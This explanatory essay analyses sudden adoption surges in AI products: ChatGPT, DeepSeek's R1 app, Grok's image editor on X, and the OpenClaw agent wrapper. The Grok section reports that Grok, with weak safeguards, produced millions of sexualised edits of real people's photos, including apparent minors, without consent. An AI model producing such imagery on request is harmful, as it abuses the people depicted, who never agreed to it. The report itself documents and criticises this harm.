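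Both could be correct. Similarweb counted visitors to a website, some of whom might have seen only a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity, or left without opening an account. Someone who used both a phone and a laptop might have been counted twice. The insiders' figure of five million visits a day allows a rough check. It comes to about 150 million visits a month, which is one or two each for 100 million people, or five each for 30 million. The lower average suggests that many people were just curious, while the higher one suggests more actual use.

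The lower figure is the better count of users because it came from people who had seen internal data. They were anonymous, though, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not want to advertise rapid growth. When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had reached 2 million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. The Verge still used the 30 million figure in 2024, after interviewing four leaders of the ChatGPT team.

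Even by the lower number, the launch was extraordinary, since Instagram needed nearly a year to get its first 10 million users. The choice between the two numbers doesn't affect the size of the forecasting error, because the bets were about the first week. But it does affect the chart of fast-growing companies that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, which uses the 100 million figure. By the insiders' figures, ChatGPT had less than a third of that many users after two months.

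It is less clear how many of the first users stayed. The fact-checking website Lenz quotes a Yahoo article as saying that ChatGPT had one million weekly users a month after launch. The article was about a study by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. If that figure is right, at least half of the 2 million people Brockman had announced were not using ChatGPT in a given week, and nearly all the growth to 30 million came in January. But Yahoo may have confused weekly users with the million people who signed up in the first five days.

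The same study reported more than 100 million logged-in weekly users after one year. Pokémon Go lost most of its British players within months, but ChatGPT's audience kept growing, so even if curiosity drew people in the first week, it cannot explain the first year.

### Chatbots that did not take off

Meta released a free chatbot, BlenderBot, a few months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. In November 2022 the company put Galactica, a model for scientific writing, on the web and took it down after three days because it had generated false research. Both failures made OpenAI's staff more pessimistic about ChatGPT's launch.

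Like ChatGPT, BlenderBot offered a large language model in a free chat window. Those features seem to explain ChatGPT's success, but BlenderBot had them and failed, so they were not sufficient. Meta had designed BlenderBot mainly for open-ended conversation, whereas people used ChatGPT in its first 24 hours to fix code, write recipes and do homework. BlenderBot also used a different model, and a difference in capability may partly explain the difference in what people could do with the two products.

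Galactica is weaker evidence, because Meta withdrew it before anyone could tell how many people wanted it. ChatGPT also made things up, and Schulman told Heaven that this had been the team's biggest concern. OpenAI had called ChatGPT a research preview from the start. Critics attacked its errors and many schools banned it, but OpenAI left it online, and its audience had time to grow.

Google had built chatbots called Meena and LaMDA. According to TwinMind's summary of his interview, Schulman regarded them as specialised systems that took on a persona and were meant for fun rather than practical work such as reorganising computer code. He was describing a competitor's products, and the public had not been able to judge them for itself. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, finished an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. Several companies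 therefore had a model that could hold a conversation, but OpenAI was the one that released a general-purpose version to everybody.

OpenAI had already shown a chatbot at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, earlier in 2022, but The Verge reports that it attracted almost no attention. Developers at a demonstration watch someone else's examples, so their reaction is a poor way to predict what the public will do with its own questions.

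### Whether better tuning was a gain in capability

OpenAI's staff may have been too modest when they said that the model was hardly more capable than its predecessors. Leike said in the same interview that ChatGPT was "more aligned with what humans want to do with it", and Schulman said it was quicker to infer what a person meant. Most people would call a model better if it gave good answers where the old one gave poor ones, whatever its test scores.

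Capability, though, depends on the result that a *competent* user can get. Suppose an expert gets a useful answer 80% of the time from either model, while a beginner gets one 30% of the time from the old model and 70% from the new. Friction has fallen because the beginner no longer needs the expert's skill, but capability has not changed because the expert gains nothing. If the expert's rate had also risen, the tuning would have added capability.

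Schulman's remark about test scores fits the first description, but the tests of that time mostly consisted of single questions. They would have missed an improvement in keeping track of a long exchange, which was the purpose of the conversational data. He also said that ChatGPT was a bit more factual than other models in limited checks before launch. So its capability probably improved somewhat, even for experts.

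OpenAI's staff had reasons to understate how new ChatGPT was. They did not want to oversell it, and they had treated the safety bar for earlier models as sufficient for this one, a decision that was easier to defend if little had changed. But companies usually exaggerate how new their products are. Rivals at larger firms also complained that the technology wasn't very new, though they had their own motive for saying so.

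InstructGPT had already made the largest change in how people addressed a model, from elaborate prompts to plain requests, but it was on the API for ten months without drawing a mass audience. This is evidence that tuning alone did not cause ChatGPT's surge. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI offered InstructGPT to developers and nobody tested that exact model in a free public chat window.

BlenderBot, by contrast, offered a free chat window without a model suited to everyday tasks, and it drew few people. The two cases together suggest that tuning and packaging depended on each other to attract users. A lack of raw capability was not what had kept people away, since the public adopted ChatGPT in large numbers when OpenAI had a far stronger model, GPT-4, almost finished.

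Many early testers had the chat interface and a tuned model and still did not use it much, which is harder to explain. Brockman said they did not know what to ask. After the public launch, Schulman watched his Twitter feed fill with screenshots of other people's conversations. Each screenshot showed readers something they could try, so having a large number of users may have removed an obstacle that no small test could. This is a guess. Three months after the launch, Leike told Heaven that he would love to understand what was driving the popularity, but said, "We don't know".

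### From 100 million to 1.2 billion

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and, according to The Verge, 300 million by December 2024. OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

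The company repeated that number at a briefing on 2 December 2026 and added that more than 100 million people or business seats were paying. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, puts this at roughly one weekly user in twelve, so most people still use ChatGPT for free four years after its launch.

OpenAI later set its expectations too high rather than too low. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reports that it aimed for one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, a target it reached seven months late. The Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, writes that it reached 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, and blames competition from Google and Anthropic for the slowdown. OpenAI was therefore 10% to 20% short of its target at the end of 2025, whereas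 the highest guess in the Atlantic's betting pool had been too low by a factor of ten. By then the company had three years of its own user counts to extrapolate from, and its private forecast may have been closer than its target.

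## DeepSeek's free app in January 2025: a change of price

Two years after ChatGPT gave the public a free chatbot, DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, gave them a free reasoning model. It released the model, R1, on 20 January 2025, and six days later its app was first in the US App Store. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which OpenAI charged for. But price was not the only change, since R1 also showed users its reasoning and a news story about cheap Chinese AI spread in the same week.

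### From V3 to the top of the App Store

- **20 November 2024:** DeepSeek (2024) put an early version of R1 on its website. It was free, with a limit of 50 messages a day, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article from the time.
- **December 2024:** DeepSeek released V3, a general model that answers without reasoning at length first.
- **10 January 2025:** The app appeared in the US App Store. DeepSeek (2025) announced it five days later as "100% FREE" and powered by V3.
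- **20 January:** DeepSeek released R1 and made it available in the app and on the website.
- **26 January:** The app took first place in the US App Store. It had been 31st two days earlier, according to All Global News' *DeepSeek AI Chatbot Surpasses ChatGPT in App Store Rankings*.
- **27 January:** Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by as much as 17%.

### What R1 and o1 could do, and what they cost

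DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model further. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for all three models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each got right.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
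| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and on most of the programming tests, but was clearly worse at recalling facts. DeepSeek's researchers had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so they used OpenAI's own scores for it, and the two companies may have run the tests differently. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a more independent comparison in which people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. That ranking adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

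In January 2025, only paying ChatGPT subscribers could use o1, and the cheapest plan cost $20 a month. R1 was free and unlimited on the web and in the app, as Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post. For developers, who pay by the amount of text, o1 cost about 27 times as much as R1, according to VentureBeat's figures.

ChatGPT already had a free version, so people who just wanted a chatbot didn't save any money. DeepSeek had made a *reasoning* model free, and only people with harder questions had much use for one.

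### Watching a model reason

When the preview appeared, The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* pointed out that DeepSeek let users read its model's reasoning as the model produced it, while OpenAI showed them only a summary.

DeepSeek's researchers first trained a version called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its working in the right place, rather than writing these reasoning steps by hand. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote more and checked itself more often. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. But its working could switch between English and Chinese, which made it hard to follow.

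For R1, the researchers therefore added a reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered the coding score, but they used it anyway because people preferred text they could read. DeepSeek was thus making a decision about the interface while still training the model.

Most people had never watched a model work through a problem. Even just before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model on any given day. DeepSeek's visible reasoning gave people something to read while they waited, and sometimes let them spot where an answer had gone wrong. Ariel (2025), an app analyst, wrote in *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT*, "I really like the way it reasons." That is one person's opinion, and no experiment has compared R1 with an otherwise identical model that hides its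 reasoning.

Many of the app's new users may not have seen any reasoning, because they had to turn on a mode called DeepThink to use R1. On 27 January, Reuters (2025) still described the assistant as powered by V3. If DeepSeek's users changed such settings as rarely as ChatGPT's free users did, most of them were chatting with V3.

### Downloads and active users

All Global News quotes figures from the data firm Sensor Tower showing that more than 80% of the app's downloads up to 27 January came in the preceding seven days. The app had been out for about 17 days, so average daily downloads were at least 5.7 times as high in that week as in the ten days before it. This qualifies as an adoption discontinuity, although ten days is a short baseline.

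The download total is less certain. All Global News puts it at 2.6 million by 27 January. Gulf News' *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India* reports 16 million in the app's first 18 days, compared with 9 million for ChatGPT's app. If those 18 days began on 10 January, they ended only a day or so after the 2.6 million count. The estimates must differ in method or starting date. The comparison with ChatGPT is unfair because people had been using ChatGPT's website for months before it had an app.

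By April 2025, the app had 54 million monthly users, according to a Sensor Tower estimate published by the venture capital firm BOND. About 34% were in China, 9% in Russia and 4% in the United States. The estimate leaves out everyone who used DeepSeek in a browser, and the data for China and Russia may be incomplete.

The American share works out to about 2.4 million people, which is small for an app that had recently topped the American chart. But chart rank depends on how many people are downloading an app at the time, not on how many keep using it.

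### What DeepSeek expected

No forecast by DeepSeek for the app has come to light, so its expectations have to be inferred from what it did.

On 27 January DeepSeek limited new registrations. The company blamed "large-scale malicious attacks", not demand, in a notice quoted by Verdict (2025). A security expert told Landi (2025), in *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns*, that DeepSeek might have been restricting sign-ups strategically because of international concerns about the app's security. The limits are therefore weak evidence that the company had underestimated demand.

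The suspension of API payments is better evidence. In early February, DeepSeek stopped developers from adding credit to their accounts and cited "server resource constraints", according to Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*. A company is unlikely to do this for show, because turning away paying customers loses revenue. DeepSeek accepted payments again after nearly three weeks, but The Japan Times (2025) reported that it was still short of capacity during the day.

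Even so, a chip shortage could explain the lack of servers just as well as a low forecast could. Chinese companies had trouble getting advanced chips, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes hardware as a constraint on DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's strategy also suggests that it was not planning for a mass audience. According to a Reuters profile republished by Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, DeepSeek had "deliberately avoided app-building" and hoped that other companies would build consumer products on its models. But it released an app ten days before R1, so it must have wanted some consumers to use it.

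DeepSeek had misjudged the effect of a low price before. In 2024 its V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that July, translated by MR Online, that he was "very surprised" and "We didn't expect pricing to be such a sensitive issue." He was talking about competitors' reactions, not about how many people would use a free app. He said this six months before the January surge, so the surge could not have influenced his recollection.

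### How rivals changed their free versions

On 23 January, three days after R1's release, Sam Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Microsoft made o1 free in its Copilot assistant on 29 January, and OpenAI released o3-mini two days later. In February, OpenAI began showing users a fuller version of o3-mini's reasoning.

The timing suggests that DeepSeek only partly influenced these decisions. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024, so the model itself was not a response to R1. Altman made his promise to free users before DeepSeek's app reached first place, so if he was reacting to DeepSeek at all, he was reacting to R1's release and not to the surge in downloads.

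The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba also released new models within days, according to Tech.co's *First Apple and Now Google*. Training a model takes much longer than that, so they could have changed little besides the release date.

### Free access, the news story or the model

Free access alone did not cause the surge. V3 was free, and a preview of R1 that showed its reasoning had been free two months before the app took off. The app also had a Deep-Think mode before R1 arrived. Other companies' free chatbots did not rise with DeepSeek's app. On 26 January, Google's Gemini was 29th in the US chart and Microsoft's Copilot was 344th, according to Ariel.

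Price helps explain why R1 spread and o1 did not. OpenAI had been selling o1, a model of similar ability, since December without a comparable rush. Ariel found that Algeria and Egypt supplied the most downloads on Google Play, ahead of the United States, and $20 a month is a much larger share of a typical income in those two countries. China led on the iPhone, with 35% of downloads, but OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so Chinese users were not choosing between a free service and a paid one.

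Usage among ChatGPT's free users is evidence against a large latent demand for free reasoning models. They could use o3-mini from the end of January 2025, yet hardly any of them were using a reasoning model on a given day just before GPT-5 came out. Removing the price was not enough to bring wide use, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the option or had few questions that needed it.

News coverage clearly added to the surge, but the fall in Nvidia's shares cannot have started it. The app had passed a million downloads and reached first place before the American stock market opened on Monday 27 January. That day, Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) reported that the app's success had raised doubts about America's lead in AI, while DeepSeek's claim of low training costs moved share prices in Asia. The app then climbed from 14th to first place on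 Google Play in the United States by 28 January.

Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but that covers only the work done on top of V3's base model. Training cost also has little to do with what users paid, since a company can give away a model that was expensive to train. The news coverage may have attracted people who cared about neither the training cost nor the price and wanted to see the Chinese app they had heard about.

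V3 is the closest thing to a control for the effect of the model. It came from the same Chinese company and was also free, but its reception was much quieter. The app's daily downloads rose at least fivefold only after R1 came out. But R1 also solved twice as many of the AIME problems as V3, and it showed its reasoning.

Whether price or capability explains the surge therefore depends on which model R1 is compared with. R1 was much more capable than V3 at the same price to users, and about as capable as o1 at a much lower price. People who had only used free chatbots got a better model, while ChatGPT subscribers mainly got a lower price. The surge supports the view that a model can spread suddenly without being better than the best one on sale, but it cannot show how far R1 would have spread at $20 a month or without the headlines.

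### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek still has a large audience, but it no longer leads in China. In May 2026 it had 130 million monthly users there, behind ByteDance's Doubao with 382 million and Alibaba's Qwen with 167 million, according to the research firm QuestMobile, cited in TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). The April 2025 estimate came from a different firm, so comparing the two would not give a reliable growth rate.

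DeepSeek's newest surge is in DeepSeek Harness, software that runs agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) reported that Harness grew from 271,000 daily users in the last week of September 2026 to 1.54 million in the week ending 4 November, another 5.7-fold rise, this time over five weeks. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026), the growth followed the release of a desktop version, so packaging is a plausible cause. The count includes only people who connect to DeepSeek's own servers. Harness is open source, so the true number may be higher.

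DeepSeek's revenue has stayed small relative to its use. The company took in about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* (2026). That puts its revenue in 2025, the year of its surge, at about $7 million, or 13 cents for each person who used the app in April 2025.

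## Grok's image-editing button in December 2025: a change of placement

Just before Christmas 2025, the social network X, formerly Twitter, made a free image editor easier to find by adding a button to its website for altering any picture that anyone had posted. The editor was part of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which owned X at the time. By 8 January, Grok had publicly posted more than four million images. Researchers classed between two fifths and two thirds of them as sexualised, depending on the definition, and most of those showed women.

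### What Grok could already do

X users could already alter each other's pictures with Grok before December 2025. By April 2025 at the latest, they could press and hold a picture in the phone app and choose Grok from a menu, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025). They could also tag Grok in a reply to someone's post, and its account would reply publicly with an altered image. Outside X, Grok had its own app and website. In summer 2025, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Desmarais, Euronews, 2026).

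People had also misused Grok this way before. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind non-consensual intimate images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would publicly undress women in images on X.

The new button appeared when a user moved the mouse over a picture. It opened a text box, and Grok returned the altered picture within seconds. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reports that X turned the feature on for everyone's pictures, did not notify the people who had posted them and offered no way to opt out. Roboin pointed out on 26 December that Grok could already edit pictures, but that more people might use the feature now that they could see it.

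The model may also have changed a little. Tech Brew (2026) attributes what followed to "a December update to Grok's image-creation feature", which could mean the button, the model or both. But Grok had been fulfilling such requests for at least seven months, so a new capability is an unlikely explanation.

### From Christmas to 14 January

Users were complaining about the button on 24 December, and Musk advertised it the next day. Use took off on 29 December, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), and some accounts mistakenly give that as the launch date. On 31 December Musk also shared sexualized images that Grok had made, including one of himself.

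X first responded officially on 3 January, when it threatened to suspend users who made illegal content but announced no changes to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 8 or 9 January (reports differ on the date), X limited Grok's public image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) adds that this restriction also applied to subscribers.

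*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, used an analytics company's data to count the images Grok's account posted. The account posted 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, a 14-fold rise. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, counted 4.6 million over a period that began two days earlier. The two totals differ by about 200,000 images, which covers 29 and 30 December and leaves about 110,000 of the 311,762 for the week before.

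| Period | Images a day | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 22–28 December | about 16,000 | The button appeared on the website |
| 29–30 December | about 100,000 | The trend spread among users |
| 31 December–8 January | about 490,000 | Musk shared his own examples |
| After the first restriction | significantly fewer | Public requests required a subscription |

The first two rows are rough because they depend on the difference between two rounded totals, which may not come from the same data. Even so, daily output clearly rose far more than 14-fold from its level before Christmas, probably 20- to 40-fold. This was an adoption discontinuity in the number of images, but the number of people making them may have grown less, since one person could request hundreds.

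### Two estimates of the sexualised images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people, which scales up to an estimated 3,002,712. Using AI and a manual check, the researchers also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to an estimated 23,338.

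With a sample of this size, chance error in the larger estimate is about 1% either way. The estimate for children depends on only 101 images, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification mistakes could matter more. The tool had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines the share of flagged images that were really sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool found.

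Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether those images were sexual. People then checked a selection. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

Most of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million comes from what each team counted. The nonprofit included men and children, and its definition covered anyone in swimwear. The two extra days in its count added about 130,000 sexualised images, roughly a tenth of the gap.

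A third sample supports the newspaper's figure of 41%. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined about 20,000 images collected between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Images of women in minimal attire therefore made up about 43% of the total, although the dates and classifier differed from the newspaper's.

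Neither of the two large estimates shows how many of the people depicted had consented. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect the requests or the original photographs. Some of the originals may already have been sexualised, and some images may not have started from a photograph. Its estimate of 3 million therefore covers all sexualised images, and the number Grok made without the subject's consent could be much lower.

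Grok posted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on 5 and 6 January, according to an outside researcher cited in The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other five leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour.

### Did the button cause the surge?

The counts are weaker evidence about the button than they appear, because they cover only images that Grok's account posted publicly. Users who edited a picture with the button did not tag Grok, and the result stayed out of the public feed (Belanger, 2026, *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing*). Most of the 4.4 million images must therefore have come from tagged replies, which had been available since at least May. The button may have made people aware that Grok could edit pictures, and it probably produced many more images that nobody outside the company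 has counted.

The timing also counts against the button as the main cause. The button had been on the website for about four days before the number of public images rose sharply. The steepest rise came a week after the launch, though people may have discovered the button later because of Christmas.

The first restriction came closer to an experiment. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that public requests had been free, with daily limits. X began to charge for them but left the button free, adding friction to only one route. Conger and colleagues report that the number of public images fell significantly. The Verge's *In nine days, Grok shared 1.8 million sexualized images of women* (2026) notes that the sexualised ones tailed off but did not stop.

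The number of public images fell after X began charging users to tag Grok, which suggests that free public replies had sustained the surge. If the button had been producing those images, the charge should have made little difference. But some users probably moved to the button or the separate app, where researchers couldn't see the results. X had also threatened to suspend offenders by then, and several governments had opened investigations, so the charge may not account for the whole fall.

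### Weak safeguards and imitation

The second restriction left the editor in place but limited the edits Grok would make. After 14 January, Grok's account stopped fulfilling most requests for the kind of image that had caused the outcry, although Conger and colleagues found that it still produced some milder ones. X could evidently have prevented much of the harm without removing the button or the public replies.

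The Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse, examined 1,625 requests made on 7 January for abusive images. Its paper *Grok'd* reports that more than half used repeated wording, which a simple filter could have caught. Users would have found other wording, but a filter would have stopped the easiest requests.

Weak safeguards explain why the surge took this form, but not why it happened in late December. Users had been able to get such images from Grok since at least May, yet before Christmas it was posting only about 16,000 images of any kind a day.

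Imitation fits the timing better. Grok's answer appeared under the original post, where every reader could see that the request had worked and how to copy it. Screenshots may have spread ChatGPT in a similar way, but on X people could try the idea without leaving the page. Imitation would also produce the repeated wording that CIR found.

The trend had begun before Musk joined it. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for requests of this kind and found a recent one from 17 December, an increase on 27 December and hundreds by 30 December. Musk then posted, and the number of images per day rose to about five times its level in the two days before his posts. Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, argues that Musk's participation drew much more attention to what Grok would do. This is plausible, but public images had already risen about sixfold within days, so some of the later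 growth would probably have happened anyway.

The three causes depended on each other. Users would have had little to copy if the safeguards had been stronger, and few people would have seen the examples if the replies had not been public. The button's contribution is the hardest to establish. The case is better evidence for the effect of placing an image generator inside a social network than for the effect of adding one button. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that earlier tools had never had "the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

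### People harmed without using Grok

Most of the products described so far mainly exposed the people who chose to use them. Here, one person made the request and another appeared in the picture. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief on AI Forensics' findings, reports that 95% of posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to other people's posts. About 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men, and most of the people in the sexualised images were women.

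The 95% shows that people usually edited something another person had posted, but it does not measure abuse, because a reply can concern a cartoon or the replier's own photograph. The person who had posted the original had not agreed to the editing, was not notified of it and could not turn it off. Leaving X did not fully protect people, because anyone could upload a photograph of someone who had no account. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which three teenagers from Tennessee allege that abusers used school photographs to make illegal images of one of them.

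User numbers are a poor guide to how many people the image-editing button could harm. A thousand users could harm 10,000 people if each targets ten different people, but only one if they all target the same celebrity. The image counts don't establish the number of victims either, because one person may appear in many images.

Complaints give a partial measure of the harm. Deepfake Watch reports that Australia's online safety regulator opened an investigation after complaints of image-based abuse had doubled since late December. The doubling could understate the increase in abuse, because many victims never complain, or overstate it, because publicity may have encouraged more victims to complain.

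The harm also continued after Grok made an image. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the nonprofit's sample were still accessible on 15 January, the day after X's second restriction.

In April 2026, X added a photo editor, with Grok built in, to the window where people write posts (Engadget, *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now*, 2026). It works on a picture the user is about to post. The user can still choose a photograph of somebody else, but no longer sees an invitation to edit on every picture in the feed.

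### Evidence of what X and xAI anticipated

No known forecast estimated how many people would use the button or how many images they would make. The daily limits on free requests show that X expected some people to use Grok heavily, but companies often set such limits to control computing costs.

X's reports to the European Union suggest that the company gave the risk little attention. EU law requires very large platforms to assess their services' risks, including before launching major new functions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

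These facts suggest neglect, but they cannot show whether the company failed to foresee the misuse or foresaw it and went ahead. 404 Media had described the same misuse seven months earlier, so X and xAI could easily have known it was possible, but they might reasonably have failed to predict how quickly it would grow.

In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI. According to Dupré, they allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. X disputes the states' account. It blames people who worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and says it acted promptly to tighten them.

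X gained attention from the surge. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images, and Musk praised the growth in users. But their welcoming the surge does not show that X planned it. If the states are right, the developer misjudged the public's reaction, not demand, so this case is weaker evidence of misprediction than Pokémon Go or ChatGPT.

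*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) and other early coverage included the statement "we've identified lapses in safeguards." The statement came from Grok's own account, and a chatbot's reply is not a reliable record of what its maker knew. X's official statement that week admitted no such fault.

### The investigations by December 2026

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the Grok case in October. Reuters reported that the Philippines and Malaysia blocked Grok but lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions.

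After the 14 January restrictions, Grok's separate app and website could still produce sexual images in private. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, 2026, *X continues to host CSAM content*).

Masnick reports that police have also arrested several people accused of using Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. But Dupré notes that, according to the American centre that receives such reports, more than 90% of those from xAI lack the information needed to act on them. xAI also sued a user in July.

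The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok and announced an investigation on 26 January. Vergnolle writes that the Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, in the week that a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

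## OpenClaw in early 2026: an outside developer's wrapper

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project to connect WhatsApp to other companies' models. ChatGPT, the DeepSeek app and Grok all came from companies that had trained the underlying models, but Steinberger had no model of his own. OpenClaw is a *wrapper*, software that gives access to an existing model through a new interface or set of tools. Few people used OpenClaw for the first two months, but in late January 2026 its website drew two million visitors in a week.

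### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs continuously on the user's computer or on a rented server. It links messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram to a language model, and gives that model access to files, email, a web browser and the command line. The user chooses the model, which can run locally or on a company's servers. OpenClaw is free, but the companies that host models may charge for the text the models process.

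Suppose a user sends it a text message asking it to move a dentist's appointment:

1. The Gateway passes the message to the model, along with notes about the user and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with an action, such as opening the calendar.
3. The Gateway performs the action and sends the result back to the model.
4. These steps repeat until the model has finished, and the user gets an answer in the same chat.

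The notes are ordinary text files that both the user and the agent can edit, and they carry information from one conversation to the next. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article about the surge, separate files hold facts about the user, rules for the agent's behaviour and information about its tools.

OpenClaw can also act without a new message. By default, the agent reads a checklist every 30 minutes and decides whether anything needs doing, according to the UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine*. Users can also schedule other tasks, such as sorting their email at six each morning, and install "skills", add-ons that consist mainly of written instructions for a particular job.

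### Existing parts in a familiar app

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly pointed out that none of these parts was new. Programmers had been giving models a lasting memory for years, scheduled tasks were decades old, and WhatsApp and Telegram already let outside software send and receive messages. Binns (2026) adds in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that Steinberger borrowed the idea of skills partly from Anthropic. A competent programmer could therefore have equipped a model in much the same way before OpenClaw, so by the definition used here its release changed packaging more than capability.

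The combination made agents easier to use from day to day. Earlier agent toolkits, such as AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph, required users to write code. With OpenClaw, people could start a task from their phone in an app they already used, and the agent could message them first.

Getting started was still hard. The UN University Campus Computing Centre describes OpenClaw as available to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message, but also quotes a project maintainer's warning that it was "far too dangerous" for people who could not use a command line. O'Reilly's writer spent a long time restricting what the agent could access before trusting it. Unlike ChatGPT, which had removed most of the difficulty of getting started, OpenClaw mainly made things easier for people who had already installed it.

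### From a weekend project to OpenAI

Steinberger made his first recorded change to the code on 25 November 2025, according to Willison (2026). The project soon took the name Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic's lawyers asked for a different name. It became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. When the final name was announced, the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

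The surge began after someone posted about the project on Hacker News, a technology forum, in late January. A post by the vendor GPTProto Official describes a chart of OpenClaw's share of traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. In the chart, the share rose from about 0.8% in the last two weeks of January to 13% by mid-February, a 16-fold increase within about three weeks. The post is a weak source and in places confuses OpenClaw with Claude Code, but even half that increase would be an adoption discontinuity.

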